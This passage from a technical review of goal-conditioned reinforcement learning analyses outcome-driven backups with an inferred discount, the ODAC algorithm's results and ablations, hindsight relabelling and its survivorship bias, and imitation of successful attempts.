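The published formula uses the average Q-value at the next state instead of V(s′), so it omits the action penalty there, although the objective contains V. The two values are equal only if the policy matches the prior in the next state. If the prior is uniform over four actions and the policy always chooses the same one, the omission makes the odds of continuing four times too high. The published formula also averages over the current action, but the recursion still holds if c depends on that action, as it does in the calculations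 below.

Corollary 2 covers the case in which the agent does not infer the arrival time and simply keeps the geometric prior. Then c = γ at every step, the divergence between them is zero, and the backup becomes

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · log p(g | s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

This is an ordinary backup with a constant discount and a reward of (1 − γ) · log p(g | s, a). The assumed chance of arrival is 1% at every step, however far the agent is from the goal.

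On the grid, this assumption makes the objective useless. No first move can reach the goal, so log p(g | s, a) is minus infinity at the start. Multiplying it by one hundredth still gives minus infinity, so every policy gets the same value. The inferred discount avoids this by setting c = 1 wherever the next step cannot reach the goal, which removes the infinite term. In a noisy continuous environment, the log-probabilities are finite, but the fixed discount still penalizes the agent at every step for not having reached the goal.

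Other researchers had already used discounts that change from step to step, but a designer set the values. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, lets the discount depend on the state, the action and the next state, with a discount of zero marking the end of a task. In one example, a simulated taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, with extra penalties for turning. A discount of zero at the pick-up made the taxi ignore which way it would be facing afterwards, and it earned −8 in total. A discount of 0.1 produced the optimal route, which earned −7.7. White also tried attaching the zero to the state of being at the platform with the passenger on board, rather than to the pick-up itself. The taxi then kept returning to the platform and never delivered anyone, because each return cut off its future penalties. Badly designed shaping rewards can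 create the same kind of loop.

### One backup by hand

Suppose the log-probability of reaching the goal on this step is −2, the value of the next state is −8, and the prior probability of continuing is 0.99. The inferred log-odds of continuing are −8 + 2 + 4.6 = −1.4, so c is about 0.20. The table compares the resulting backup with the fixed-discount one.

| | Inferred discount | Fixed discount |
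|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing, c | 0.197 | 0.99 |
| Arrival now: (1 − c) · (−2) | −1.61 | −0.02 |
| Penalty: −KL(c ‖ 0.99) | −3.20 | 0 |
| Arrival later: c · (−8) | −1.58 | −7.92 |
| Backed-up value Q | −6.39 | −7.94 |

The inferred discount gives the higher value even though it incurs a penalty of 3.20. Substituting the optimal c into the backup shows why:

Q(s, a) = log[ (1 − γ) · p(g | s, a) + γ · exp E[V(s′)] ]

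With the numbers above, this is log(0.01 · e⁻² + 0.99 · e⁻⁸) = log(0.00135 + 0.00033) = −6.39. The first term is the probability that the agent arrives now, and the second that it arrives later. Later arrivals make up 0.00033/0.00169 of the total, or about 0.20, which matches the inferred c. The dynamic discount is thus an application of Bayes' rule, giving the probability that the agent has not yet arrived, given that it reaches the goal.

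The fixed discount averages the two logarithms, while the inferred discount takes the logarithm of the averaged probabilities. The logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms, so the inferred discount gives a bound at least as high.

The backup still depends on the prior probability of continuing. If that probability were 0.9, the same transition would back up to −4.28, because the prior probability of arriving at this step would be ten times as high. The designer no longer sets the discount directly but still chooses the prior used to infer it.

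### Comparison with the ANY query

Like the outcome-driven backup, the backup for the ANY query combines success now with success later. It multiplies the later term by 1 − p(e | s, a), the probability that the event does not happen now, instead of by γ. If the event is reaching the goal, with probability e⁻² = 0.135 on this step, the ANY backup gives −2.00, far above the outcome-driven backup's −6.39. The outcome-driven value is lower because success now counts only if the clock also stops now, which has a prior probability of 1%.

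The gap widens when an agent gets repeated chances. Suppose it has a 10% chance of being at the goal after each step, independent of earlier steps. Under ANY, its probability of success is 65% after ten steps and approaches 100% with more. In the outcome-driven model, the probability stays at 10% however long the agent continues, because success depends only on where the agent is when the clock stops.

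The ANY backup subtracts p(g | s, a) from 1, so it needs a probability. In a continuous space, p(g | s, a) is a density, which can be greater than 1. For example, a movement with a standard deviation of 1 mm has a peak density of about 4 per centimetre, which would make 1 − p about −3. The outcome-driven backup avoids this problem because it never subtracts the density from 1. Changing the unit of length shifts all its values by the same constant, so the policy stays the same.

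With random dynamics, the ANY backup is also biased when estimated from old data, because it takes the logarithm of an average over next states and a stored transition contains only one. Fu and colleagues also derive a variational version that holds the dynamics fixed, but its score for an attempt is a logarithm that involves all the steps together, so it can't be split into a separate reward for each step. They leave extensions to Q-learning for later work.

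The distribution over arrival times solves this problem. Given c, the target r(s, a) + c · V(s′) is linear in the value of the next state, so averaging over stored transitions gives the right answer. This lets Rudner and colleagues use off-policy learning. However, the agent remains too cautious about chance events, as in the fixed-time derivation.

### States with no way back

In one simulated task, a four-legged robot called the Ant has to walk to a given position and adopt a given pose. Rudner and colleagues plotted the inferred probability of continuing over one attempt, and it dropped as the robot fell over. They conclude that the agent learns, in effect, to end an episode when it reaches a state it cannot recover from.

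The inferred probability of having arrived rises when the robot fails because the inference takes success as given and estimates only when it happened. Suppose the robot is walking, the log-probability of reaching the goal on the next step is −20, and the next state has a value of −8. Arrival later is then far more plausible than arrival now, and c differs from 1 by less than one in ten million. If the robot instead falls and the next state has a value of −30, arrival now is still very unlikely but is more plausible than arrival later. c drops to 0.0045, so the backup gives almost no weight to what happens after the fall.

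The discount should therefore drop when prospects get worse, but it need not stay low. If the robot lies on its back and nothing it does changes its chances, the best policy is to follow the action prior, and the value of the next state equals log p(g | s, a). The two terms cancel in the formula for c, which returns to 0.99. This fits the researchers' description, in which termination becomes highly likely when the robot first reaches the irrecoverable state.

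The drop also limits how much a bad future can lower an action's value. With γ = 0.99, Q cannot be lower than log p(g | s, a) − 4.6. Falling has a value of −24.6 with the inferred discount and −29.9 with the fixed one, so the inferred discount makes falling look less bad.

This can change which behaviour is optimal. For example, one route passes close to the goal once, with a log-probability of −2, and then stays far away at −20 forever. Another stays at a moderate distance, with −7 at every step. Ignoring action penalties, the first route scores slightly higher under the inferred discount (−6.61 against −7), but far lower under the fixed discount (−19.82 against −7). The inferred discount suits a goal that the agent has to reach only once. If the agent should also stay there, or remain upright afterwards, the fixed discount is closer to the intention.

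### Convergence

Theorem 2 shows that repeated backups lead to the best policy under two assumptions. The number of actions must be finite, and the process must be ergodic, which roughly means that the agent keeps returning to every state whatever its starting point. The theorem has three parts:

- For a fixed policy, applying the backup repeatedly makes the Q-function converge to the one in Theorem 1, from any starting estimate.
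- Choosing actions in proportion to p(a | s) · exp Q(s, a) never lowers the objective, and neither does updating the arrival-time distribution with Proposition 2.
- Alternating between evaluation and improvement converges to a policy and an arrival-time distribution with Q-values at least as high as those of any other pair, for every state and action.

The first part holds because the backup shrinks errors. In the worked example, an error of 1 in the estimate of V(s′) causes an error of 0.197 in Q for a given c, compared with 0.99 under the fixed discount. Rudner and colleagues rely on White for the general result. When discounts vary between transitions, errors still shrink as long as the process is ergodic and the discount is below 1 in at least one state, because the agent keeps returning to that state. By Proposition 2, c is strictly below 1 whenever the log-probability of the goal is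 finite. The action penalty is bounded because there are finitely many actions, and under a uniform prior it cannot exceed the logarithm of their number.

The second part follows because the old policy is always among the candidates for the new one, so the best candidate cannot be worse. The proof of the third part is less complete. It uses the objective's concavity in the arrival-time distribution for a fixed policy, then assumes without proof that the objective is concave in the distribution and policy together. With finitely many states, finite log-probabilities and a discount that may depend on the action, a standard argument gives the same conclusion. The backup that optimises over actions and discounts together also shrinks differences between estimates, so only one Q-function can satisfy it.

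Rudner and colleagues add that optimising both the policy and the arrival time makes the lower bound V at least as high as optimising the policy alone does. A higher bound does not guarantee that the agent reaches the goal more often.

The assumptions also exclude most of the tasks the method was designed for. Robot movements are continuous, so there are infinitely many actions. A robot that cannot get up again violates ergodicity within an attempt, although one can follow White and treat the reset before the next attempt as an ordinary transition with a discount of zero. The theorem also assumes both exact values for every state and action and the true probability of reaching the goal. Neural networks only approximate the policy and the Q-function, and an update that improves the estimate in one state can make it worse in another, so the convergence guarantee does not apply to them.

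## The Outcome-Driven Actor-Critic algorithm and its results

The convergence proof does not cover neural networks, so the evidence for using this backup on robots comes from experiments. Rudner and colleagues built an algorithm around the backup, Outcome-Driven Actor-Critic (ODAC), and tested the algorithm on six simulated tasks. Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, alongside a Q-function, the critic. ODAC also trains a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action.

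### The training loop

ODAC repeats the following steps:

1. The agent receives a goal, acts for 50 or 100 steps depending on the task, and stores each transition in a replay buffer together with the goal.
2. It stores extra copies of these transitions in which a state from later in the same attempt replaces the goal. This is hindsight relabelling, and the agent applies it to 80% of its training data.
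3. It draws a batch of 256 transitions and adjusts the dynamics model to make the observed next states more probable.
4. For each transition, it uses the model to compute log p(g | s, a), the log-probability of the goal as the next state. From this and the critic's estimate for the next state, it infers the probability of continuing, c, and then the reward.
5. It moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards r(s, a) + c · V(s′).
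6. It adjusts the policy to favour actions with high Q-values while keeping its choices fairly random.

The agent runs one round of updates for every step it takes in the environment. The action prior is uniform, so the penalty for departing from it acts as an entropy bonus. To estimate V(s′), the agent samples one action a′ from its current policy and computes Q(s′, a′) − log π(a′ | s′).

The reward is a formula that accepts any goal, so the agent can also compute it for relabelled goals without needing a person to judge whether the attempt succeeded.

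### Changes to the backup in practice

ODAC caps c at its prior value of 0.99. Rudner and colleagues added the cap because a discount of 1 can make training numerically unstable, but the cap also changes the objective. The formula for c gives more than 0.99 whenever the next state's value is higher than log p(g | s, a). This is usually the case when the agent is some way from the goal and has learned how to get closer. ODAC then sets c to 0.99, so the backup becomes the fixed-discount one.

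Far from the goal, the reward therefore differs from the one in the derivation. At each step, the agent receives 1% of log p(g | s, a), which depends on its location, instead of a flat penalty of about 0.01. The dynamic discount differs from the fixed one only when the next state's value is lower than log p(g | s, a), which means the agent's prospects have worsened.

ODAC also computes c from the single next state in the stored transition, whereas the derivation uses the average value of the possible next states. This makes c higher after good luck and lower after bad luck, so the backup gives good luck more weight. That weighting brings back some of the optimism that Rudner and colleagues excluded by holding the dynamics fixed.

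Log-probabilities also vary greatly in size between tasks, so ODAC divides each reward by a running average of the largest absolute reward in each batch. It then multiplies the entropy bonus by a coefficient that it adjusts during training to keep the policy's entropy above a target. Both the coefficient and the target, which is minus the number of action dimensions, come from Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard off-policy method for maximum entropy reinforcement learning. This target, rather than the noise in the robot's movements, largely determines how much weight ODAC gives to reaching the goal relative to staying close to the prior.

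The normalisation also affects the formula for c, which subtracts log p(g | s, a) from the critic's estimate. Both terms must be on the same scale, but the paper's appendix describes dividing only the rewards. The main text also multiplies log p(g | s, a) by (1 − c), while the appendix's pseudocode omits this factor. Anyone reimplementing ODAC would have to resolve both issues.

ODAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates for the next state. A policy trained to maximize Q-values tends to choose actions whose values a critic overestimates, and two separately trained critics are less likely to overestimate the same action. The estimates come from copies of the critics that move 0.1% of the way towards the current versions at each update, which keeps the training targets steady.

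### Six tasks with one distant goal

In the first task, a point has to get around a block in the middle of a square arena. The others use simulated robots. Sawyer and Fetch are robot arms, and the Window and Faucet tasks come from MetaWorld, a benchmark with hand-designed rewards.

| Task | What the goal specifies |
|---|---|
| 2D | A position on the far side of the block |
| Ant | Torso position (5 metres from the start), orientation and eight joint angles |
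| Sawyer Push | Positions of the hand and a puck |
| Fetch Push | Position of an object |
| Sawyer Window | Positions of the hand and the window, with the window closed |
| Sawyer Faucet | Positions of the hand and the faucet, with the faucet turned by 90 degrees |

Rudner and colleagues gave the agent the same goal in every attempt and deliberately placed that goal far from the start. They measured the straight-line distance between the final state and the goal, scaled so that an untrained agent scores 1, and averaged it over four random seeds.

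They compared ODAC with four other methods:

- Hindsight experience replay (HER) uses relabelling with a sparse reward that depends on whether the agent is within a set distance of the goal.
- Universal value density estimation (UVD) adds a model of which states the agent will visit in future.
- DISCERN learns its reward by training a classifier.
- SAC received a hand-made reward, namely the benchmark's own on the two MetaWorld tasks and the straight-line distance to the goal on the other four.

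ODAC outperformed virtually every method on all six tasks. The only exception was the 2D task, where SAC learned slightly faster, but ODAC caught up within a few tens of thousands of steps. Videos on the project page show ODAC pushing an object to its target, while a policy trained with a sparse reward fails.

Rudner and colleagues also report that ODAC often finished orders of magnitude closer to the goal than the other methods, but their figures make this hard to take literally for most tasks. ODAC's final distance from the goal was 0.017 times the distance before training on the 2D task, but 0.19 times on Fetch Push and 0.35 times on Sawyer Push. On Sawyer Push, an agent that made no progress would finish only about three times as far from the goal as ODAC.

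The 0.35 still reflects some success at pushing. The hand starts about 21 cm from its target, and the puck starts about 30 cm from its own. An agent that moved only its hand into place would score about 0.83.

The comparison with SAC on the MetaWorld tasks is less informative than it looks. The goal includes a hand position, which the researchers set to where the window or faucet starts. An agent trained on the benchmark's reward has no particular reason to bring its hand back there after closing the window. If the measured distance covers the whole goal, as the description suggests, such an agent scores worse than ODAC even when it has done the task. Success rates for the window and faucet tasks would have shown how often each method completed them.

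### Removing one component at a time

The ablations, which replace parts of ODAC, give a cleaner comparison. One version keeps c at 0.99. Another replaces the learned dynamics model with a fixed-width distribution centred on the current state, as if the robot never moved. A third makes both changes. The table gives the final distance multiplied by 100, with standard errors in brackets.

| Task | ODAC | Fixed discount | Crude model | Both |
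|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | 1.7 (1.20) | 1.0 (0.24) | 1.2 (0.14) | 1.3 (0.29) |
| Ant | 9 (0.48) | 12 (0.41) | 11 (0.57) | 13 (0.20) |
| Sawyer Push | 35 (2.7) | 37 (1.5) | 34 (1.5) | 38 (3.1) |
| Fetch Push | 19 (6) | 53 (13) | 15 (3) | 66 (15) |
| Sawyer Window | 5.4 (0.62) | 7.9 (0.71) | 5.0 (0.62) | 6.0 (0.12) |
| Sawyer Faucet | 13 (4.2) | 37 (8.3) | 15 (3.3) | 38 (7.2) |

The crude model did about as well as the learned one. It was slightly better on four tasks and slightly worse on two, and only the difference on Ant was large compared with the standard errors.

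The discount mattered more, but mainly on two tasks. Holding it fixed raised the final distance from 19 to 53 on Fetch Push and from 13 to 37 on Faucet. With four seeds, each difference is only about two and a half standard errors, so either could be partly luck. But the distance also rose with the crude model, from 15 to 66 on Fetch Push and from 15 to 38 on Faucet, so luck is unlikely to explain all four differences. The effect was small but clear on Ant, and within the noise on the 2D task and Sawyer Push.

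Rudner and colleagues also tested whether planning with its dynamics model would help the agent. They compared ODAC with an agent that used the same model to look one step ahead, and gave both agents four updates per environment step instead of one. The planning agent solved the 2D task, with a final distance of 0.87 compared with ODAC's 0.74, but made no real progress on the other five, where it scored between 96 and 116.

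This result supports the claim that a model can be good enough for computing rewards but not for planning. The researchers acknowledge that a better model might have helped the planning agent, so the result does not show that planning is a worse approach. The experiment also shows how much ODAC's results can vary. Its average on Ant was 33 with a standard error of 27, which would result if three seeds finished at about 6 and the fourth at about 114, further from the goal than an untrained agent. On Sawyer Push it scored 58, compared with 35 in the ablation study.

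In another Fetch Push experiment, the researchers drew a new goal for each attempt uniformly from all the reachable ones. UVD then performed about as well as ODAC, and both beat the other methods. Varied goals act as a curriculum, because the agent learns skills from easy goals that it needs for hard ones. In the 2D task, for example, it can learn to go around the block from goals above the block. Much of ODAC's lead over UVD on Fetch Push thus seems to depend on training with a single distant goal. This condition is realistic, because drawing goals uniformly requires knowing which states are reachable.

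### The learned reward is mostly a distance

How much of ODAC's reward the agent actually learns depends on the form of its dynamics model.

In the main text of their paper, Rudner and colleagues describe a network that outputs both the centre and the width of a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially on either side. According to the appendix, however, the width was fixed at 0.00001 for the Ant and Sawyer tasks, and the network learned only the centre. If ŝ is the predicted next state, b the width and d the number of coordinates in the goal, then

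log p(g | s, a) = −(1/b) · Σ |gᵢ − ŝᵢ| − d · log(2b)

The sum is the L1 distance between the predicted next state and the goal, which adds up the differences in each coordinate. The last term is a constant. The log-probability is therefore a negative distance, multiplied by 100,000 and shifted. (The appendix calls 0.00001 a standard deviation, which would change the multiplier but not the shape.)

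This width does not describe the robot's real randomness. If the coordinates are in metres, it corresponds to a hundredth of a millimetre. Missing the goal by 1 cm then lowers the log-probability by 1,000, compared with 0.5 for the gripper in the fixed-time example. Values this large would overwhelm the entropy bonus, but ODAC divides the rewards by their largest absolute value. With a fixed discount, the multiplier of 100,000 cancels almost completely, leaving roughly the distance to the goal as a fraction of the largest distance in a typical batch.

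The crude model always predicts the current state, so log p(g | s, a) is the negative distance from the current state to the goal and does not depend on the action or on anything the agent has learned. If the discount is also fixed, ODAC becomes an ordinary maximum entropy method with hindsight relabelling and a distance reward that a designer could write in one line. This version came within four points of full ODAC on four of the six tasks.

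The researchers ran a version of the algorithm on an 8-by-8 grid, storing the dynamics in a table that did not represent distances between cells. The model initially gave every cell the same probability, and each iteration moved it 1% of the way towards the true dynamics. After 100 iterations, the log-probability of moving into the goal was about −0.5 from a neighbouring cell and about −5.2 from every cell farther away. Because the value was the same in all the farther cells, the model could not guide the agent towards the goal from there.

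The agent still solved the grid within 100 iterations, and its reward became informative everywhere because the inferred discount depends on values that the backup propagates from the goal. But the researchers updated all cells of the table at once using the true dynamics, so the agent did not have to find the goal by exploring. On a robot, an agent that has never been near the goal has no such values, so the distance has to guide it.

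### What the designer still chooses

If the reward is a distance, it depends heavily on the choice of coordinates. The Ant's goal combines positions in metres, joint angles and an orientation written as a quaternion, a set of four numbers. If the angles are in radians, an error of one radian at a single joint adds the same penalty as being a metre away. Switching to degrees would make the joints count 57 times as much, even though the goal would describe the same pose. Every orientation also has two quaternions, q and −q, and the L1 distance between them is at least 2, so an ant in exactly the right pose can receive the same penalty as one that is two metres away.

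The distance can also increase when the agent makes progress. In Sawyer Push, the hand starts 25 cm from its target and the puck 35 cm from its own, for a total L1 distance of 60 cm. The puck has to move to the right, so the hand must first get to its left. A hand 5 cm to the left of the puck is 50 cm from its target, which raises the total to 85 cm. The agent therefore receives a lower reward for several steps before it can start pushing, as it would with a badly chosen shaping term. The critic can learn to account for the later gain, but ODAC finished furthest from the goal on Sawyer Push.

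In the Window and Faucet tasks, the goal helps guide the hand to the object it has to move, because the hand's target is the initial position of the window or faucet. A shaping term that rewarded reaching the handle would have much the same effect. The designer of Fetch Push chose to specify only the object's position in the goal, so the agent doesn't get this guidance.

Coordinates are harder to choose when the goal is an image. In other chapters of his thesis, Pong trains a network to compress each image into a short list of numbers and uses the distance between these lists as the reward. This worked better than the other rewards he tried.

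Rudner and colleagues' claim is more defensible if it concerns only task-specific rewards, and both the paper and Pong's thesis often phrase it that way. The MetaWorld designers wrote a separate reward function for each task, while ODAC used essentially the same formula for an ant, a window and a faucet. This saves real work for a designer who already has sensible coordinates and can write down the goal state. But people still chose the likelihood family, its width and the coordinates, which together make up a generic reward function.

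### What the dynamic discount adds

The inferred discount is the part of ODAC that a distance reward lacks. Rudner and colleagues do not explain in detail why it helped so much on Fetch Push and Faucet, but the formulas suggest a reason for Fetch Push. In that task, the reward stays the same until the agent touches the object, and early pushes are as likely to move the object away from the goal as towards it.

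Suppose the object is 10 cm from the goal, each centimetre of distance lowers the log-probability by 1,000, and the object stays wherever the next push leaves it. Without the constant, the entropy bonus and the normalisation, the backed-up values are as follows.

| What happens to the object | Fixed discount | Inferred discount with cap |
|---|---|---|
| It stays where it is | −10,000 | −10,000 |
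| It moves 1 cm closer | −9,010 | −9,010 |
| It moves 1 cm further away | −10,990 | −10,005 |

With the fixed discount, a bad push lowers the value as much as a good push raises it. A push that is equally likely to go well or badly therefore has a value of −10,000, the same as leaving the object alone, and an agent whose pushes usually go wrong learns to avoid the object. With the inferred discount, a bad push lowers the value by only 5, because the backup treats the moment before the push as the likely time of arrival and gives almost no weight to what follows. The uncertain push then has a value of about −9,500, so the agent has a reason to keep pushing the object.

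Part of this benefit comes from computing c separately for each stored transition. If c depended on the average next state, as in the derivation, the uncertain push would be worth −10,000 under both discounts. The gain on Fetch Push may therefore come partly from an approximation that the theory does not justify. The explanation is also incomplete, because Sawyer Push involves pushing too but gained almost nothing.

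The same indifference to bad outcomes would be a drawback where mistakes have serious consequences, because an agent that gives little weight to knocking an object away will explore more but also break more things.

The remaining new contributions are a backup that infers when the agent reaches the desired outcome and works with old data, and some evidence that this backup helps on hard manipulation tasks. The experiments support the dynamic discount better than they support the idea that a reward emerges without design.

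### Later work

No independent group appears to have published a replication of ODAC's results, and later researchers have used the theory more than the algorithm. *Mismatched No More* (2021) derives a lower bound on the log-probability of reaching a goal for an agent that trains inside a learned model of its environment. The agent's reward includes a log-probability term for reaching the goal on the next step, similar to ODAC's, and a term that penalises transitions the model gets wrong. Adding a learned discount would make the bound exact, and the objective would then resemble a model-based version of ODAC.

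The exact bound, however, requires the learned dynamics to be optimistic, favouring sequences that end well, and they may need to depend on the whole history instead of just the current state. The researchers had no algorithm for optimising the exact bound. ODAC keeps the true dynamics, which makes its objective easier to optimise but generally leaves a gap between its bound and the true log-probability when the environment is random.

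*Simplifying Model-based RL* (2022) also derives an optimal distribution over discounts, which it uses for short sequences that the agent generates with its model, but it starts from a supplied reward. *Learning Generative Models with Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the fixed-time form of the problem to learn a generative model. Each example in a training set becomes a goal, and a policy learns to produce it at the last step while staying close to a shared base policy.

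In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) present the strongest challenge to ODAC's use of a distance. They also gave the agent one distant goal and no reward, but they used a contrastive critic, which doesn't need a distance between states. It learns to distinguish the real future states of an attempt from states of other attempts. The tasks included putting a lid on a box and inserting a peg into a hole, and a random policy failed 600,000 times in a row on each of the robot tasks.

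The agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid and 15,895 with the peg. Before that, it learned to move its hand, then to nudge objects and then to pick them up. It outperformed methods with dense rewards, as well as a version of itself that trained on a range of easy and hard goals designed by people. This last result is surprising given how much varied goals helped UVD. Liu and colleagues write that they lack a clear theoretical understanding of why their method explores so well.

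## Relabelling past attempts with the goals they reached

Hindsight relabelling, which ODAC uses for most of its training data, is much older than ODAC. It needs only a sparse reward, not an inferred one, and it was the first practical way to train robots to reach goals without reward shaping.

### Values that take the goal as an input

A goal-conditioned value function, Q(s, a, g), estimates how good action a is in state s when the goal is g. Kaelbling's table of distances was an early version. A table can't cover a robot's continuous positions, so in 2015 Schaul and colleagues used a neural network that receives the goal along with the state. They called it a universal value function approximator. Training moves each estimate towards the usual target, with the goal added throughout:

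r(s′, g) + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g)

The network can also estimate values for states and goals it never trained on, because nearby goals usually call for similar actions.

Relabelling does not make the reward less sparse. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, point out that in a noisy environment with n dimensions, the chance of landing within a distance ε of the goal shrinks in proportion to εⁿ. In six dimensions, halving ε makes success 64 times rarer, and the goal-conditioned network in their experiment no longer learned anything.

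### A failed push as a successful example

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) solved this problem by having the agent also learn from goals it reached by accident. Suppose a robot arm has to push a box to a mark 30 cm away. The reward is −1 after each step that leaves the box off the mark and 0 when the box is on it. The arm pushes three times, and the box stops at 12 cm.

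| Push | Box position afterwards | Reward for the 30 cm goal | Reward for a 12 cm goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 9 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 12 cm | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the attempt earns the same rewards as one in which the arm never touches the box. Their method, HER, gets more out of it:

1. The agent stores the three transitions with the original goal.
2. It picks a goal that the attempt did reach, here 12 cm, and recomputes the rewards.
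3. It stores the transitions again with the new goal and rewards.
4. An off-policy method trains on random batches of both kinds.

The critic now has a successful example for 12 cm, and the network applies some of what it learns to 15 cm. As the agent improves, its attempts end in places that are harder to reach, so the relabelled goals become harder too. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum.

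Relabelling is valid because the goal influences which action the agent chooses but not what the action does. The third push would have moved the box from 9 to 12 cm whatever the arm was aiming for. However, an agent aiming for 12 cm might have pushed differently, so the attempt is not a sample of its policy for that goal. Relabelling therefore makes the data off-policy (*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, 2026), but Q-learning and similar methods can still use it.

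The designer has to supply a rule that computes the reward for any goal and a way to tell which goal a state achieves. For the box, both need only the box's position.

### The 2017 experiments

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested HER on a toy task in which the state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a random pattern. A standard deep Q-learning agent solved the task only up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible patterns. With HER, the same agent solved it with up to 50 bits, which have about 10¹⁵ patterns, far too many to explore.

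They then trained a simulated Fetch robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. The learning algorithm, DDPG, solved none of the three tasks on its own. With a bonus for visiting rarely seen states, it made some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, it solved all three almost perfectly. An attempt counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the target for pushing and lifting, or within 20 cm for sliding.

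HER worked best when it picked replacement goals at random from states later in the same attempt, with four or eight relabelled copies for each original. With four copies, relabelled data makes up 80% of the total, the same share as in ODAC. HER also helped when every attempt had the same goal, but the agent learned faster with varied goals.

The researchers ran the lifting policy on a real robot without further training, and it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it in simulation with 1 cm of noise added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

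Rewards based on distance to the goal failed on every task, with or without HER. In some runs, the agent learned not to touch the box. The researchers suggest this happened because a distance reward penalises pushes in the wrong direction, as it did for the fixed-discount version of ODAC on Fetch Push.

HER can't relabel experiences the agent never had, though. If the gripper never lifts the box, every relabelled goal lies on the table. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore started half of the training attempts at lifting from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the task without this head start, and HER always failed. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they didn't need the head start if some of the goals were on the table.

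### Credit for a lucky result

Relabelling can mislead the agent when the same action can have different results. Suppose a robot can reach its charging station by a short cut or a detour. The short cut takes one step, but 30% of the time the robot gets stuck for the rest of the attempt. The detour takes three steps and always works. With a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, the short cut is worth 0.70 and the detour 0.9² = 0.81, so the robot should take the detour.

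Now suppose the robot tries the short cut 100 times with the station as its goal, and HER adds four relabelled copies of each transition. The table shows the number of training examples whose goal is the station.

| | Examples | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 100 | 70 |
| Relabelled | 280 | 280 |
| Total | 380 | 350 |

The estimated value of the short cut is 350/380, or 0.92, so the robot chooses it over the detour. Each of the 30 failures also has four relabelled copies, but these count as successes at reaching the place where the robot got stuck, so relabelling adds no examples of failing to reach the station to the critic's training data. Conditioning exactly on success produces the same optimism about the dynamics.

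In *USHER*, Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) call this survivorship bias. In their grid example, the direct route crosses an area that stops the robot 75% of the time. An agent trained with HER took that route and reached the goal less often than an ordinary Q-learning agent.

Blier and Ollivier constructed a more extreme case by adding an action that moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there. They proved that HER overestimates this action for every goal, and in their experiments the agent learned to always choose it. They also proved that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments where every goal is reachable. In such environments, the state and action determine the next state, so knowing what the agent reached later adds no information about that next state. This may explain why HER works well on simulated robots, which are often deterministic or nearly so.

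Schramm and colleagues correct the bias by weighting the examples. Weights alone can't restore failures missing from the data, so they also mix in goals drawn independently of the attempt. For the short cut, suppose half the examples have independent goals and half relabelled ones. Failures then make up 15% of the examples for the station instead of the true 30%. The formula gives each failure a weight of 2 and each success a weight of 0.82, which restores the correct estimate of 0.70. Learning becomes unstable when weights vary a lot, so the researchers limit the range of the weights, which brings back some of the bias.

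Recorded demonstrations can cause a related error even without relabelling. Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe a windy corridor beside lava. The demonstrator can feel the wind and moves forward only when it is safe, but the learner has no information about the wind. In the data, moving forward almost always leads to the goal, so the learner overvalues it. To correct this, they assume that moving forward would have failed whenever the demonstrator chose another action. If the demonstrator moved forward 60% of the time and always safely, the learner can only be sure that moving forward is safe at least 60% of the time.

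### Imitating relabelled attempts

If every attempt is a successful example for the goal it reached, the agent could copy it without a critic. In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) train a policy this way. The agent makes an attempt, pairs each state with every later state as a goal, and trains the policy to predict the action it took in the earlier state. An attempt of 50 steps gives 1,225 examples. The agent then repeats the process with the updated policy.

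On four of five simulated tasks, this method matched or beat both HER and a standard on-policy method. On the fifth, opening a door, it did slightly worse than the on-policy method. The method was also less sensitive to training settings than HER. Ghosh and colleagues proved that in a deterministic environment, perfect imitation gives the best policy for being at the goal when the attempt ends, provided the data cover every action. This objective gives no incentive to arrive early, although in their tests the agent took fairly direct routes.

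Upside-down reinforcement learning, which Schmidhuber and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the same idea to rewards. The policy learns to predict the action from the state and the total reward that followed, and the user then gives it a high total as the target. Decision Transformer, a later method, does this with the type of neural network used in language models.

These policies also copy lucky actions. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three actions, each of which appears in a third of the data. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall, and the third never gives exactly 1. A third of the attempts that received 1 used the second action, so a policy that imitates those attempts chooses it a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has.

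Paster and colleagues proved that such a policy can reliably reach a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the probabilities of the next states unchanged. Their method groups attempts by what the agent did rather than by how lucky it was, and conditions on the average reward of each group. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average result, it scored 0.99 at Connect Four against a randomised opponent and 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048, while conditioning on the reward itself scored 0.80 and 0.57.

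Imitating successes still improves the policy. With enough data, it produces the posterior policy, which raised the success rate for the cup from 70% to 76%. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that one exact round of imitation never lowers the probability of success, even in a random environment. For a single action, the relative gain equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the success rates to their mean, which for the cup is (0.2/0.7)², or about 8%. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round closes only 1% of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the better action.

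This guarantee covers the probability of the chosen event, not the average reward. In the gambling example, imitation raises the chance of earning exactly 1 from 50% to 83%, but the policy still loses money on average.

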